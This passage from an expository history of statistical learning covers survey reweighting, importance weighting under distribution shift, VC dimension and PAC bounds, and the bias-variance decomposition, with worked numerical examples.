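The *Digest* could have corrected part of its error before the election, because its cards also asked how people had voted in 1932. Chance, Kerr and Palmer work through this correction in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*. Of the respondents who reported a vote in 1932, 50.7% had chosen the Republican, compared with 39.65% of actual voters. Each respondent who had voted Republican therefore gets a weight of $39.65/50.7=0.782$, and the same calculation gives each who had voted Democratic a weight of 1.197. With these weights, and others for third-party voters and non-voters, the poll predicts that Roosevelt will carry 26 states and win with 276 electoral votes.

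That is still far from the 523 he won, and the average error across the states falls only from 18.6 points to about 13 or 14. Weighting by past vote corrects the balance between 1932 Republicans and 1932 Democrats, but it assumes that the people who replied were typical of their group. Lusinchi's account suggests that the poll attracted people who wanted to register their anger at Roosevelt's New Deal, so a Democrat who had turned against him was probably more likely to reply than one who had not.

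In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method for selection that depends on something nobody recorded. Economists who want to know how wages depend on education can observe wages only for people who have jobs. Suppose that women who could earn more than their education suggests are also more likely to take a job. Wages among employed women then overstate what other women with the same education could earn. Heckman's correction has three steps:

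1. Using data on all women, with and without jobs, estimate each woman's probability of having one.
2. Find the point $a$ on a standard normal curve that has this probability to its left, and calculate $\lambda=\varphi(a)/\Phi(a)$, the height of the curve at $a$ divided by that probability.
3. Fit the wage equation to the employed women with $\lambda$ as an extra predictor.

This works because, under Heckman's assumptions, employed women earn on average $c\,\sigma\,\lambda$ more than similar women as a whole could earn. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of wages around the equation's prediction, and $c$ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on wages and those on having a job. If $\sigma$ is $4 an hour and $c$ is 0.5, the excess is $0.39 for women with a 90% chance of having a job, $1.60 for those with a 50% chance and $3.51 for those with a 10% chance. The regression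 estimates $c\,\sigma$, and the other coefficients then describe all women, not just the employed ones.

The method requires the unrecorded influences to follow a joint normal distribution, which nobody can check for people whose wages are missing. It also works poorly without a variable that affects whether a woman has a job but not what she could earn. The number of young children is a common choice, though it may also affect wages. Without such a variable, $\lambda$ is close to a straight-line function of the other predictors, and the regression can hardly separate its effect from theirs.

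### Three kinds of shift

Most corrections in machine learning instead assume that some part of the distribution stays fixed between collecting the data and using the model. The joint probability of an input $x$ and label $y$ factors as either $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the common types of shift differ in which factor changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
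|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, $p(x)$ | The relation of label to input, $p(y\mid x)$ | A clinic starts seeing older patients, but a scan of a given appearance means disease as often as before |
| Label shift | How often each label occurs, $p(y)$ | What the inputs with each label look like, $p(x\mid y)$ | Flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms are the same |
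| Change in the input-label relation | The label that goes with an input, $p(y\mid x)$ | Possibly the inputs, $p(x)$ | Spammers copy the wording of genuine bank messages, so that wording now often means spam |

Several of these can happen at once. Unlabelled inputs collected where the model is used can show that $p(x)$ has changed, but not whether $p(y\mid x)$ has.

### Importance weighting

If the model will meet some kind of case more often in use than in the sample, one can count each example of it more heavily. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities under the sample's distribution $P$ and the distribution in use $Q$. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ turns the risk in use into an average over $P$:

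$$R_Q(f)=\sum_{x,y}q(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_P[\,w\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

The ratio $w=q(x,y)/p(x,y)$ is the importance weight. Under covariate shift, $p(y\mid x)$ cancels, leaving $w=q(x)/p(x)$. Under label shift, $w=q(y)/p(y)$. For a fixed model, the average of $w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$ over the sample is an unbiased estimate of the risk in use if the weights are correct and every case possible under $Q$ is also possible under $P$. Survey statisticians have used a similar method since 1952, when Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed weighting each respondent by the inverse of their probability of selection.

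Suppose that a training collection is 90% group A and 10% group B, but the model will serve the two groups equally. The model has an error rate of 5% on A and 25% on B. On 1,000 held-out examples with the same 90/10 mix, the unweighted estimate is $0.9\times5\%+0.1\times25\%=7\%$, but the error in use will be $0.5\times5\%+0.5\times25\%=15\%$. Weighting each example by its group's share in use divided by its share in the sample corrects the estimate. The weights are $0.5/0.9=0.56$ for A and $0.5/0.1=5$ for B. The held-out examples include 45 mistakes on A and 25 on B, which count as 25 and 125 after weighting. The total is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%.

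Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 100 examples from group B. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum w_i\big)^2}{\sum w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{900\times0.56^2+100\times5^2}\approx360$$

with the unrounded weights. The rule assumes that the loss varies equally in both groups. Here it varies more in B, and the standard error is about 2.2 points, which is what roughly 260 random cases from the place of use would give. If B made up only 1% of the collection, its weight would be 50 and the same rule would value 1,000 examples at about 40. Meng's identity has a weighted version with the same penalty: unequal weights enlarge the error unless they reduce the correlation by enough to compensate.

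One can also minimise the weighted loss during training, to fit the model to the cases in use. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this method for covariate shift in 2000. For example, suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have labels 0, 1 and 4, so that the true relation is $y=x^2$, and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. The inputs make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the training data but 10%, 45% and 45% of the cases in use. Without weights, the line predicts 3.05 at $x=2$ instead of 4, and its average squared error in use is 0.49. With weights of 0.22, 1 and 4.5, it predicts 3.79 at $x=2$ and the error in use falls to 0.19, although the prediction at $x=0$ gets worse.

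A parabola would pass through all three points with or without the weights. Shimodaira showed that weights help when the model class cannot represent the true relation, because the model must make errors somewhere and the weights determine where. When the class can represent it, an unweighted fit is better in large samples, since the weights only add variance. He also proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

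The weights are rarely known in real applications. In 2004 Bianca Zadrozny described the problem for classifiers in terms of how examples are selected. If an example's chance of entering the sample depends only on its recorded input, its weight is the overall chance of selection divided by the chance for that input. In the example above, if the team collects 1.8% of the cases in A and 0.2% of those in B, and therefore 1% overall, the weights are again 0.56 and 5. When there are many input features, an analyst can estimate these chances by training a second classifier to predict which cases enter the sample.

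Kernel mean matching, which Jiayuan Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids estimating any probabilities. It needs $n$ training inputs $x_i$ and $m$ unlabelled inputs $x'_j$ from the place of use, and chooses weights to minimise

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(x'_j)\Big\|^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of features of an input, and a mathematical device called a kernel allows the list to be very long or even infinite. The weights make the average of every feature the same in the training inputs as in the new ones, subject to a cap on the size of each weight. If the only features are membership of A and of B, the weights are again 0.56 and 5.

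### Where weighting fails

Suppose a fifth of the people the model is used on belong to a third group, C, which the team never sampled, and A and B share the rest equally. The ratio $q/p$ for group C has a zero denominator, so the group cannot be weighted. A and B together contribute $0.8\times15\%=12$ points to the error rate. Group C can add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the model's error rate in use is between 12% and 32%, and more data on A and B will not narrow that range. An analyst can assume that C resembles B, but cannot check this using the sample.

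Selection on unrecorded causes is harder to notice, because all the calculations can still be done. Suppose the examples are scans and the model actually misreads 40% of scans from group B. Half of the scans it would misread are blurred, and staff discarded these without keeping a record. Of every 100 scans from B, 80 remain, and the model misreads 20 of them, so the measured error is 25%. The weights are still 0.56 and 5 and the weighted estimate is still 15%, but the true error in use is 22.5%. The correction for past vote in 1936 probably failed in the same way, and image and hospital models later had similar problems in use.

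Errors in the weights also matter. If the chance of selection for a case in group B is 0.2% and the analyst estimates it at 0.1%, every example from B counts twice as much as it should. Meng notes that a small estimated probability can give a few cases a dominating weight. Analysts therefore often trim the largest weights, which brings back some of the original bias.

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that shows what unlabelled data can and cannot settle. For two-class problems and any model $f$ in a given class,

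$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+D(P,Q)+\lambda$$

$D(P,Q)$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on inputs from $P$ and how often they disagree on inputs from $Q$. One can estimate it from unlabelled inputs if the class is not too rich. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of errors on $P$ and $Q$ that any single model in the class achieves, so it is small if some model does well on both. If a model has a risk of 7% on $P$, and $D$ is 6 points and $\lambda$ is 3 points, its error in use is at most 16%.

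But $\lambda$ depends on labels from $Q$, which are missing. Suppose a second hospital's scans look just like the first's, but its staff record disease as 0 and health as 1, the reverse of the first hospital's code. The inputs match, so $D$ is zero, but a model that is perfect at the first hospital is wrong on every scan at the second. Any model's error rates at the two hospitals add to 100%, so $\lambda$ is 100% and the bound is correct but useless. A handful of labelled scans from the second hospital would reveal the reversed code, but no number of unlabelled ones would. People who use the bound to justify a method usually have to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

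### Weights that wear off in large networks

A large neural network often resembles the parabola more than the straight line, because it can fit every training example without increasing the error on some to reduce it on others. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still matter for such networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small images of each, with weights that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared.

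The networks had also come to label individual images alike. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions gave a test image the same label. Networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed only 78% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton represented each weighting by the majority vote of nine networks.

The explanation involves the margin $m$ of a training example, which measures how far the example lies on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. For the usual classification losses, an example with weight $w$ and a comfortably positive margin contributes about

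$$w\,e^{-cm}=e^{-(cm-\ln w)}$$

where $c$ is the overall scale of the network's scores. Once every example is on the correct side, training can always lower the loss further by increasing $c$. A weight of 256 subtracts $\ln 256\approx5.5$ from $cm$. That matters when $cm$ is around 10 but hardly at all when it is 1,000. For linear models on data that a straight boundary can separate, Daniel Soudry and colleagues had already proved that the boundary approaches the one with the largest possible smallest margin. Its position depends on where the examples lie and not on how much each one counts.

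Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network coefficients, preserved some of the weights' effect. This fits this explanation, because the penalty stops $c$ from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit $c$ in this way and preserved none of the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some effect, but they could not establish why. Removing examples of one class had a clear effect where weighting had none. In the earlier 90/10 example, a team with 900 training examples from A and 100 from B would have to discard 800 from A to balance the data this way.

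The effect of the weights often takes a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model from Google, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. People usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes through the data, but the versions with extreme weights needed more than 100 passes before their predictions settled. Many networks in practical use are therefore trained too briefly for the effect to disappear. The finding also applies only to weights used in training. Weighting the losses on held-out examples, as in the correction from 7% to 15%, works the same way for any kind of model.

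*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory of why the effect of importance weighting fades, and extends it to nonlinear networks. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training stops after a finite number of steps, the weights can still affect generalisation through the margins and through the balance between the two distributions.

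*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the problem to the exponential shape of the usual losses and proposes losses that fall more slowly, as a power of the margin. If an example contributes $w/(cm)^{\alpha}$, increasing $c$ shrinks every term by the same factor, so an example with 256 times the weight keeps 256 times the influence at a given margin. The weights therefore have a lasting effect even in models that fit every example. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) considers a broad family of methods that keep the usual losses, including ones that change the weights during training to favour the groups with the highest loss. It argues that large models trained with these methods still end up close to where ordinary training would have taken them.

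Later work has mostly confirmed the original pattern. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on artificial data and the same kind of images, again found that weighting had a strong effect early in training that later faded. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examined the early phase by training a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and to separate common from rare ones by step 150, but could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

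They reproduced this order in a simplified, exactly solvable model. The time the model needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number that measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the training labels. When common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, this number is about $\sqrt R$ times larger for the distinction between common classes. At 10 to 1, the model learns to separate the common classes about three times as fast as the rare ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency make the speeds equal, but the model reaches the same end point with or without them. The experiment is tiny, and its step counts describe performance on the training images.

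Anyone who weights the training examples for a large network therefore has to decide when to stop training, and Byrd and Lipton asked whether there is a principled way to choose. One option is to stop when the weighted error on held-out examples is lowest. In the 90/10 example, that error has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences between stopping times would be hard to detect.

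## 1968 to 1989: guarantees that hold for any distribution

Held-out sets, cross-validation and importance weights all estimate a model's error after training. In the 1960s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, two researchers in Moscow, asked whether one could guarantee before training that training error will be close to population risk for any distribution. They had drafted their results by July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in 1968. They published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). That title refers only to probability theory, but the 1968 note had already described such a theorem as "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms", as Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight*.

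### From one model to a million

Suppose that someone fixes a model $f$ before seeing any data. Its losses on the $n$ examples are then independent draws with mean $R_P(f)$. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far their average can stray from that mean:

$$\Pr\big(|R_S(f)-R_P(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The inequality uses only the range of the losses, so it holds for every distribution. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, notes that Hoeffding's results stood unimproved until 1995. Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

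$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.014, so the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the population risk in at least 95% of samples.

This argument fails for a trained model, because the training program chose $f$ for its low losses on these same examples. The inequality would put the risk of a lookup table with 10,000 stored e-mails and no training error below 1.4%, but its actual risk is about 50%.

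This failure can occur without memorisation. If each of $2^{20}$ models, about a million, labels every possible e-mail by tossing a coin, all of them have a risk of 50%. On 10,000 examples, the training error of any one model will probably fall between 49% and 51%, but the lowest will typically be about 47.6%. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each model separately, but choosing the model with the lowest training error means choosing the luckiest, and its gap of 2.4 points between training error and risk is well outside the margin of 1.4.

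The remedy is to make the margin wide enough for all the models at once:

1. For any one model, the probability of a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.
2. The probability that at least one of $M$ models has such a gap is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step, the union bound, does not require the models to be independent of one another.
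3. Setting that sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

4. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class has a gap smaller than $\varepsilon$, and so does whichever one the training program picks.

For $2^{20}$ models and 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon$ is 0.030, not far above the 2.4 points in the coin-tossing example. Going from one model to a million only roughly doubles the margin, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $M$. With $2^{40}$ models the margin is still 0.040. The one condition is that the class of models must be chosen before looking at the data.

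The bound also justifies choosing the model with the lowest training error, a method called empirical risk minimisation. The chosen model's risk is at most $\varepsilon$ above its training error, which is no higher than the training error of the lowest-risk model in the class. The lowest-risk model's training error is, in turn, at most $\varepsilon$ above its risk. The chosen model's risk is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$, or 6 points in this example, above the lowest risk in the class.

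### Counting labellings instead of models

There are infinitely many straight lines in a plane, so for a classifier that separates two classes with a line, $\ln M$ is infinite. But many of these lines label a finite set of points identically. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted labellings instead of models. Their growth function $m(n)$ is the largest number of ways the models in a class can label $n$ points. If the input is a single number and each model labels inputs positive up to some threshold, the threshold can fall in only $n+1$ places relative to the points, so $m(n)=n+1$. For 10,000 points, that is 10,001 labellings out of a possible $2^{10{,}000}$.

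A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter, even if it can't shatter every set of that size. The VC dimension is a measure of the class's capacity.

Lines in the plane shatter any three points that do not lie on one line, because a line can produce each of the eight possible labellings. If all three labels are the same, the line can pass to one side of all the points. If one label differs, the line can separate that point from the other two.

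Among four points, one may lie inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. Then no line can separate it from the others, because the side of the line that contains those three points also contains their whole triangle. Otherwise, the points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. If opposite corners share a label and the two pairs have different labels, no line can separate the pairs, because the point where the diagonals cross would have to be on both sides of the line. Lines therefore cannot shatter any set of four points, and their VC dimension is 3.

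| Class of models | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Thresholds on a number line | 1 |
| Intervals on a number line | 2 |
| Lines in the plane | 3 |
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 4 |
| Flat boundaries in $k$ dimensions | $k+1$ |
| Convex polygons with any number of sides | infinite |

Most of these values appear in Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). VC dimension is often close to the number of adjustable parameters, but the two can differ greatly. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) gives the standard example of classifiers that follow the sign of $\sin(\alpha x)$. These have a single parameter $\alpha$ but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

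Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a growth function has only two possible forms. Either it equals $2^n$ for every $n$, or it grows no faster than a power of $n$. In the version that Blumer and colleagues use, a class with VC dimension $d$ satisfies

$$m(n)\le n^d+1$$

For lines, the exact count is $n^2-n+2$, so lines can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points. Norbert Sauer published the best possible general bound in 1972. He had heard the question from the mathematician Paul Erdős but later could not remember where Erdős said it had come up. Bottou suspects the question had spread from the 1968 note.

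### The bound for infinite classes

Two lines can label all $n$ examples the same way and still have different population risks, so counting labellings of the sample is not enough. Vapnik and Chervonenkis addressed this by imagining a second sample of $n$ examples, now called a ghost sample. If some model's training error is more than $\varepsilon$ from its risk, its error on the second sample will probably be close to its risk, so its errors on the two samples will probably differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. This reduces the problem to $2n$ points, which the class can label in at most $m(2n)$ ways.

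For each labelling, the question is how often a random division of the $2n$ points into halves would put many more of the mistakes in one half than in the other. The probability of a difference larger than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2n/8}$. The union bound over labellings, and a factor of 2 for the ghost sample, then give the theorem of 1971, which holds for $n\ge2/\varepsilon^2$:

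$$\Pr\Big(\max_f|R_S(f)-R_P(f)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le4\,m(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2n/8}$$

For lines in the plane, $m(2n)$ is at most $(2n)^3+1$. With $n=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.165, so the theorem guarantees that the chosen line's risk is within about 17 percentage points of its training error. A held-out set of the same size estimates the risk to within 1.4 points. Guaranteeing a margin of 5 points takes about 134,000 training examples with the theorem, but only 738 examples with a held-out set.

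Much of this looseness comes from the proof. A computer that stores a line as three 32-bit numbers can represent at most $2^{96}$ lines, and the union bound for that many models gives a margin of 0.06. Later versions of the theorem have different constants but are not always much tighter. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) still uses a form that gives a margin of 0.16 for lines when converted to error rates.

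The theorem is therefore a poor substitute for a test set, but it shows which property of a class keeps training error close to risk, namely how slowly $m(2n)$ grows. If $m(2n)$ grows like a power of $n$, the exponential factor eventually outweighs it, and the margin shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If $m(2n)=2^{2n}$, the bound never becomes useful.

### Structural risk minimisation

A richer class usually has a lower training error but a wider margin. In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed choosing the class by adding the two together, a method called structural risk minimisation. Before seeing the data, the analyst arranges classes in a nested sequence, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions $d_1\le d_2\le\dots$. The analyst then finds the lowest training error in each class and picks the class that minimises

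$$R_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\ln\frac{4\big((2n)^{d_k}+1\big)}{\delta_k}}$$

The $\delta_k$ divide the total failure probability among the classes, so the guarantee still covers the final choice. The following calculation uses an invented example with 10,000 points in a plane, three classes and $\delta_k=0.05/3$.

| Boundary | VC dimension | Training error | Penalty | Guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
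| Straight line | 3 | 20% | 16.8 points | 36.8% |
| Quadratic curve | 6 | 8% | 22.8 points | 30.8% |
| Cubic curve | 10 | 7% | 28.9 points | 35.9% |

The method picks the quadratic curve, because moving to cubics lowers the training error by one percentage point but raises the penalty by six. Mallows's $C_p$ and Akaike's criterion also add a penalty to a measure of fit, but they correct an average bias, and their correction per example is proportional to $d/n$. The penalty here covers the worst model in the class and grows roughly like $\sqrt{d\ln n/n}$. It is therefore much larger, and can lead the method to choose a class that is too simple. If cubics had a training error of 3% and a true risk of 4%, the method would still choose quadratics, because their guaranteed risk would be 30.8%, compared with 31.9% for cubics.

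Capacity need not grow with the number of input features. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a bound on the VC dimension of flat boundaries that stay at least a distance $\rho$ from every training point. If all the points fit inside a sphere of radius $r$, the VC dimension is at most about $4r^2/\rho^2+1$, however many dimensions the inputs have. With $r=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the bound is about 401, even for a spam filter with 100,000 word features. The support vector machine, which Vapnik and others developed in the 1990s, finds the boundary with the widest margin. The width of that margin isn't known before seeing the data, so a proper guarantee needs a further argument.

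### Valiant's definition of learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, made computing time part of the definition of learnability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had not considered how long it takes to find the model with the lowest training error. Under Valiant's definition, a class of rules is learnable if some algorithm, for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples, finds a good approximation with high probability in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. This approach later became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Approximately" means that the error is at most $\varepsilon$, and "probably" means that the algorithm achieves this with probability at least $1-\delta$.

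Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn that holds many marbles of $S$ types. The goal is to draw a sample that misses only types that together make up less than 1% of the marbles. With 99% probability, $200\,(S+\ln100)$ draws are enough. For ten types that is 2,921 draws, whatever the proportions in the urn. The sample may miss some rare types, but those types will rarely turn up in later draws.

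The same reasoning works for a rule about continuous quantities. In an example from Blumer and colleagues, a man has a medium build if his weight and height both fall within certain ranges, which form a rectangle on a graph. The learner sees a random sample of men, each marked as medium or not, and draws the tightest rectangle around the medium ones. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it can misclassify only men in the gap between the two.

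Now mark off a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, each wide enough to contain a fraction $\varepsilon/4$ of all men. (If the whole rectangle contains less than $\varepsilon$, the error is below $\varepsilon$ anyway.) If the sample has at least one man in every strip, the gap lies within the strips and the error is at most $\varepsilon$. A given strip is empty with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon/4)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n/4}$. By the union bound, at least one of the four is empty with probability at most $4e^{-\varepsilon n/4}$, and this is no more than $\delta$ when

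$$n\ge\frac4\varepsilon\ln\frac4\delta$$

A sample of 351 men is enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, regardless of how weight and height vary in the population or how they are related.

### Finite VC dimension as the condition for learning

Blumer and colleagues brought the two lines of work together. Leaving computing time aside, they called a class uniformly learnable if one sample size, depending only on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, is enough for every rule in the class and every distribution. They proved, under a mild technical condition, that a class is uniformly learnable if and only if its VC dimension $d$ is finite. Any method that always returns a rule from the class with no training error then succeeds with a sample of

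$$n\ge\max\Big(\frac4\varepsilon\log_2\frac2\delta,\ \frac{8d}\varepsilon\log_2\frac{13}\varepsilon\Big)$$

If a line classifies every training example correctly, 3,851 examples are enough to guarantee a risk of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples the guaranteed risk is about 2.2%, far better than the 17 points from the theorem of 1971. The guarantee is stronger because the line makes no training errors. A rule whose risk is above $\varepsilon$ classifies all $n$ examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, which falls much faster than Hoeffding's $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For the class of $2^{20}$ models, a model with no training error on 10,000 examples has a risk of at most 0.17%, compared with 3% from the earlier calculation. When labels are noisy, every model may make some training errors, and then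 the slower rate applies.

Learning fails when the VC dimension is infinite because the class can shatter sets of any size. Suppose a learner gets 10,000 examples from a distribution that gives equal probability to each of a million points that the class shatters. The learner sees at most 10,000 of these points, and the class still allows every labelling of the rest. Averaged over all labellings, any method is wrong on half the unseen points, which is at least 49.5% of the million. So for some rule in the class, the method's expected error is at least 49.5%. A larger sample does not help, because there is always a larger shattered set. This applies the earlier counting argument about unseen inputs to the labellings that a class allows.

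A class with infinite VC dimension can still be useful in practice. Convex polygons form such a class, yet Blumer and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can learn any particular polygon if the sample size may depend on the number of its sides. Learning can also be infeasible when the VC dimension is finite. Valiant observed that a cipher whose messages nobody can decode without the key is, in effect, a rule that is easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. If secure ciphers exist, there are classes that no fast algorithm can learn, even though a modest number of examples would determine a good approximation.

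### Where the guarantee stops

All these bounds guarantee only a model close to the best one in the chosen class, and the best may be poor. Sterkenburg regards this as unavoidable because any class small enough for a guarantee excludes some possibilities, and whether it excludes the right ones depends on prior knowledge. The 95% also describes the procedure, not the model it produced. The gap may exceed the margin in up to one sample in 20, and one cannot tell from the training data which samples those are.

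The bounds cover the worst model in the class and the worst distribution, so they are often far too pessimistic. Sterkenburg cites experiments from 1992 in which much smaller samples were enough. For large neural networks, the bounds usually exclude nothing. Suppose a network has at least as many parameters as training examples and stores each parameter in 16 bits. Then $\ln M$ is at least $16n\ln2$, and the union bound gives a margin of at least $\sqrt{8\ln2}\approx2.35$, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The 1971 theorem does not help either. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) explains that the theorem depends on the model being able to produce far fewer than $2^n$ labellings of $n$ points. A network can still generalise well when the bounds exclude nothing, and researchers later found networks that could fit random labels yet predicted well after training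 on real ones.

One refinement is to measure capacity on the data in hand. Give each training input a random label $\sigma_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and see how well the best model in the class can match these meaningless labels. If models also output $+1$ or $-1$, the Rademacher complexity of the class is

$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E\Big[\max_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

where the average is over both inputs and random labels. It is 1 if the class can fit any labels at all and close to 0 if it can hardly do better than chance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class has an error rate of at most

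$$R_P(f)\le R_S(f)+\mathcal R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*Statistical Learning Theory* uses $2\mathcal R$ instead of $\mathcal R$, which is valid but looser than necessary for error rates. For lines in the plane and 10,000 examples, $\mathcal R$ is at most 0.061 under any distribution. The margin is therefore at most 0.073, less than half of what the 1971 theorem gives, and it is smaller still when lines fit random labels badly on the given inputs. But if a network can fit random labels perfectly, $\mathcal R$ is 1 and the bound again guarantees nothing. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, which instead favour particular models within a class, have had more success with networks.

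No refinement of this kind removes the i.i.d. assumption. The guarantee holds for any distribution, but the training examples and the new cases must come from the same one. In the chest X-ray example, the guarantee could limit the rise from a training error of 2% to a risk of 7% at the same hospital, but not the further rise to 16% at the second one. Valiant accepted this, writing that a learned rule's behaviour on "unnatural" inputs, those that do not occur in the learner's world, is irrelevant. In the urn example, the types missing from the sample make up less than 1% of the marbles. If someone later refills the urn so that they make up half, the learner will fail to recognise half of all new marbles, even though the original guarantee was correct.

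## 1992 to 1997: the bias-variance decomposition and the no free lunch theorems

The bounds of Vapnik and Chervonenkis cover the worst case, so they are of little use for judging how much a richer class of models increases error on unseen data in an ordinary case. Averaging the error over many possible training samples is more informative. In 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat brought this approach to neural-network research by splitting a model's expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance.

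### Three polynomials and ten points

Suppose the true relation between input and label is the curve $g(x)=x(x^2-64)/100$. Between $x=-9$ and $x=9$ it rises to about 2, dips to about −2 and rises again. The training inputs are the ten odd numbers from −9 to 9, and each label is $g(x)$ plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. An analyst who does not know the curve fits polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 9 by least squares. New cases have whole-number inputs from −9 to 9, all equally likely, and fresh noise. The table gives the squared errors, averaged over all possible noise.

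| Degree | Coefficients | Training error | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 6.1 |

The noise in a fresh label contributes 1.0 to every figure in the last column, and no model can remove it. The straight line cannot follow the bends, so it does badly on both old and new cases, which is called underfitting. The cubic follows the curve closely. The polynomial of degree 9 has as many coefficients as there are points and passes through all ten, but its error on new cases is more than four times the cubic's.

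The degree-9 polynomial's predictions are least accurate near the ends of the range. At $x=8$, between the training points at 7 and 9, its prediction has a standard deviation of 6.1 around the true value, three times the height of the bends in the true curve. At $x=0$ the standard deviation is only 0.9. A degree-9 polynomial could match the true curve exactly if its extra coefficients were all zero, but least squares uses them to fit the noise.

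### Noise, bias and variance

Let $\hat f_S(x)$ be the prediction of the model fitted to sample $S$, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of that prediction over all the samples one might have drawn. A fresh label is $y=g(x)+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The error then has three parts:

$$y-\hat f_S(x)=\varepsilon+\big[g(x)-\bar f(x)\big]+\big[\bar f(x)-\hat f_S(x)\big]$$

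Squaring this gives three squares and three cross terms. The fresh noise averages zero and is independent of the sample, so its two cross terms vanish. In the last cross term, the first bracket is a fixed number and the second averages zero over samples, so that term vanishes too. What remains is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat f_S(x))^2\big]=\sigma^2+\big(g(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2+\mathbb E\big[(\hat f_S(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]$$

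**expected error = noise + squared bias + variance**

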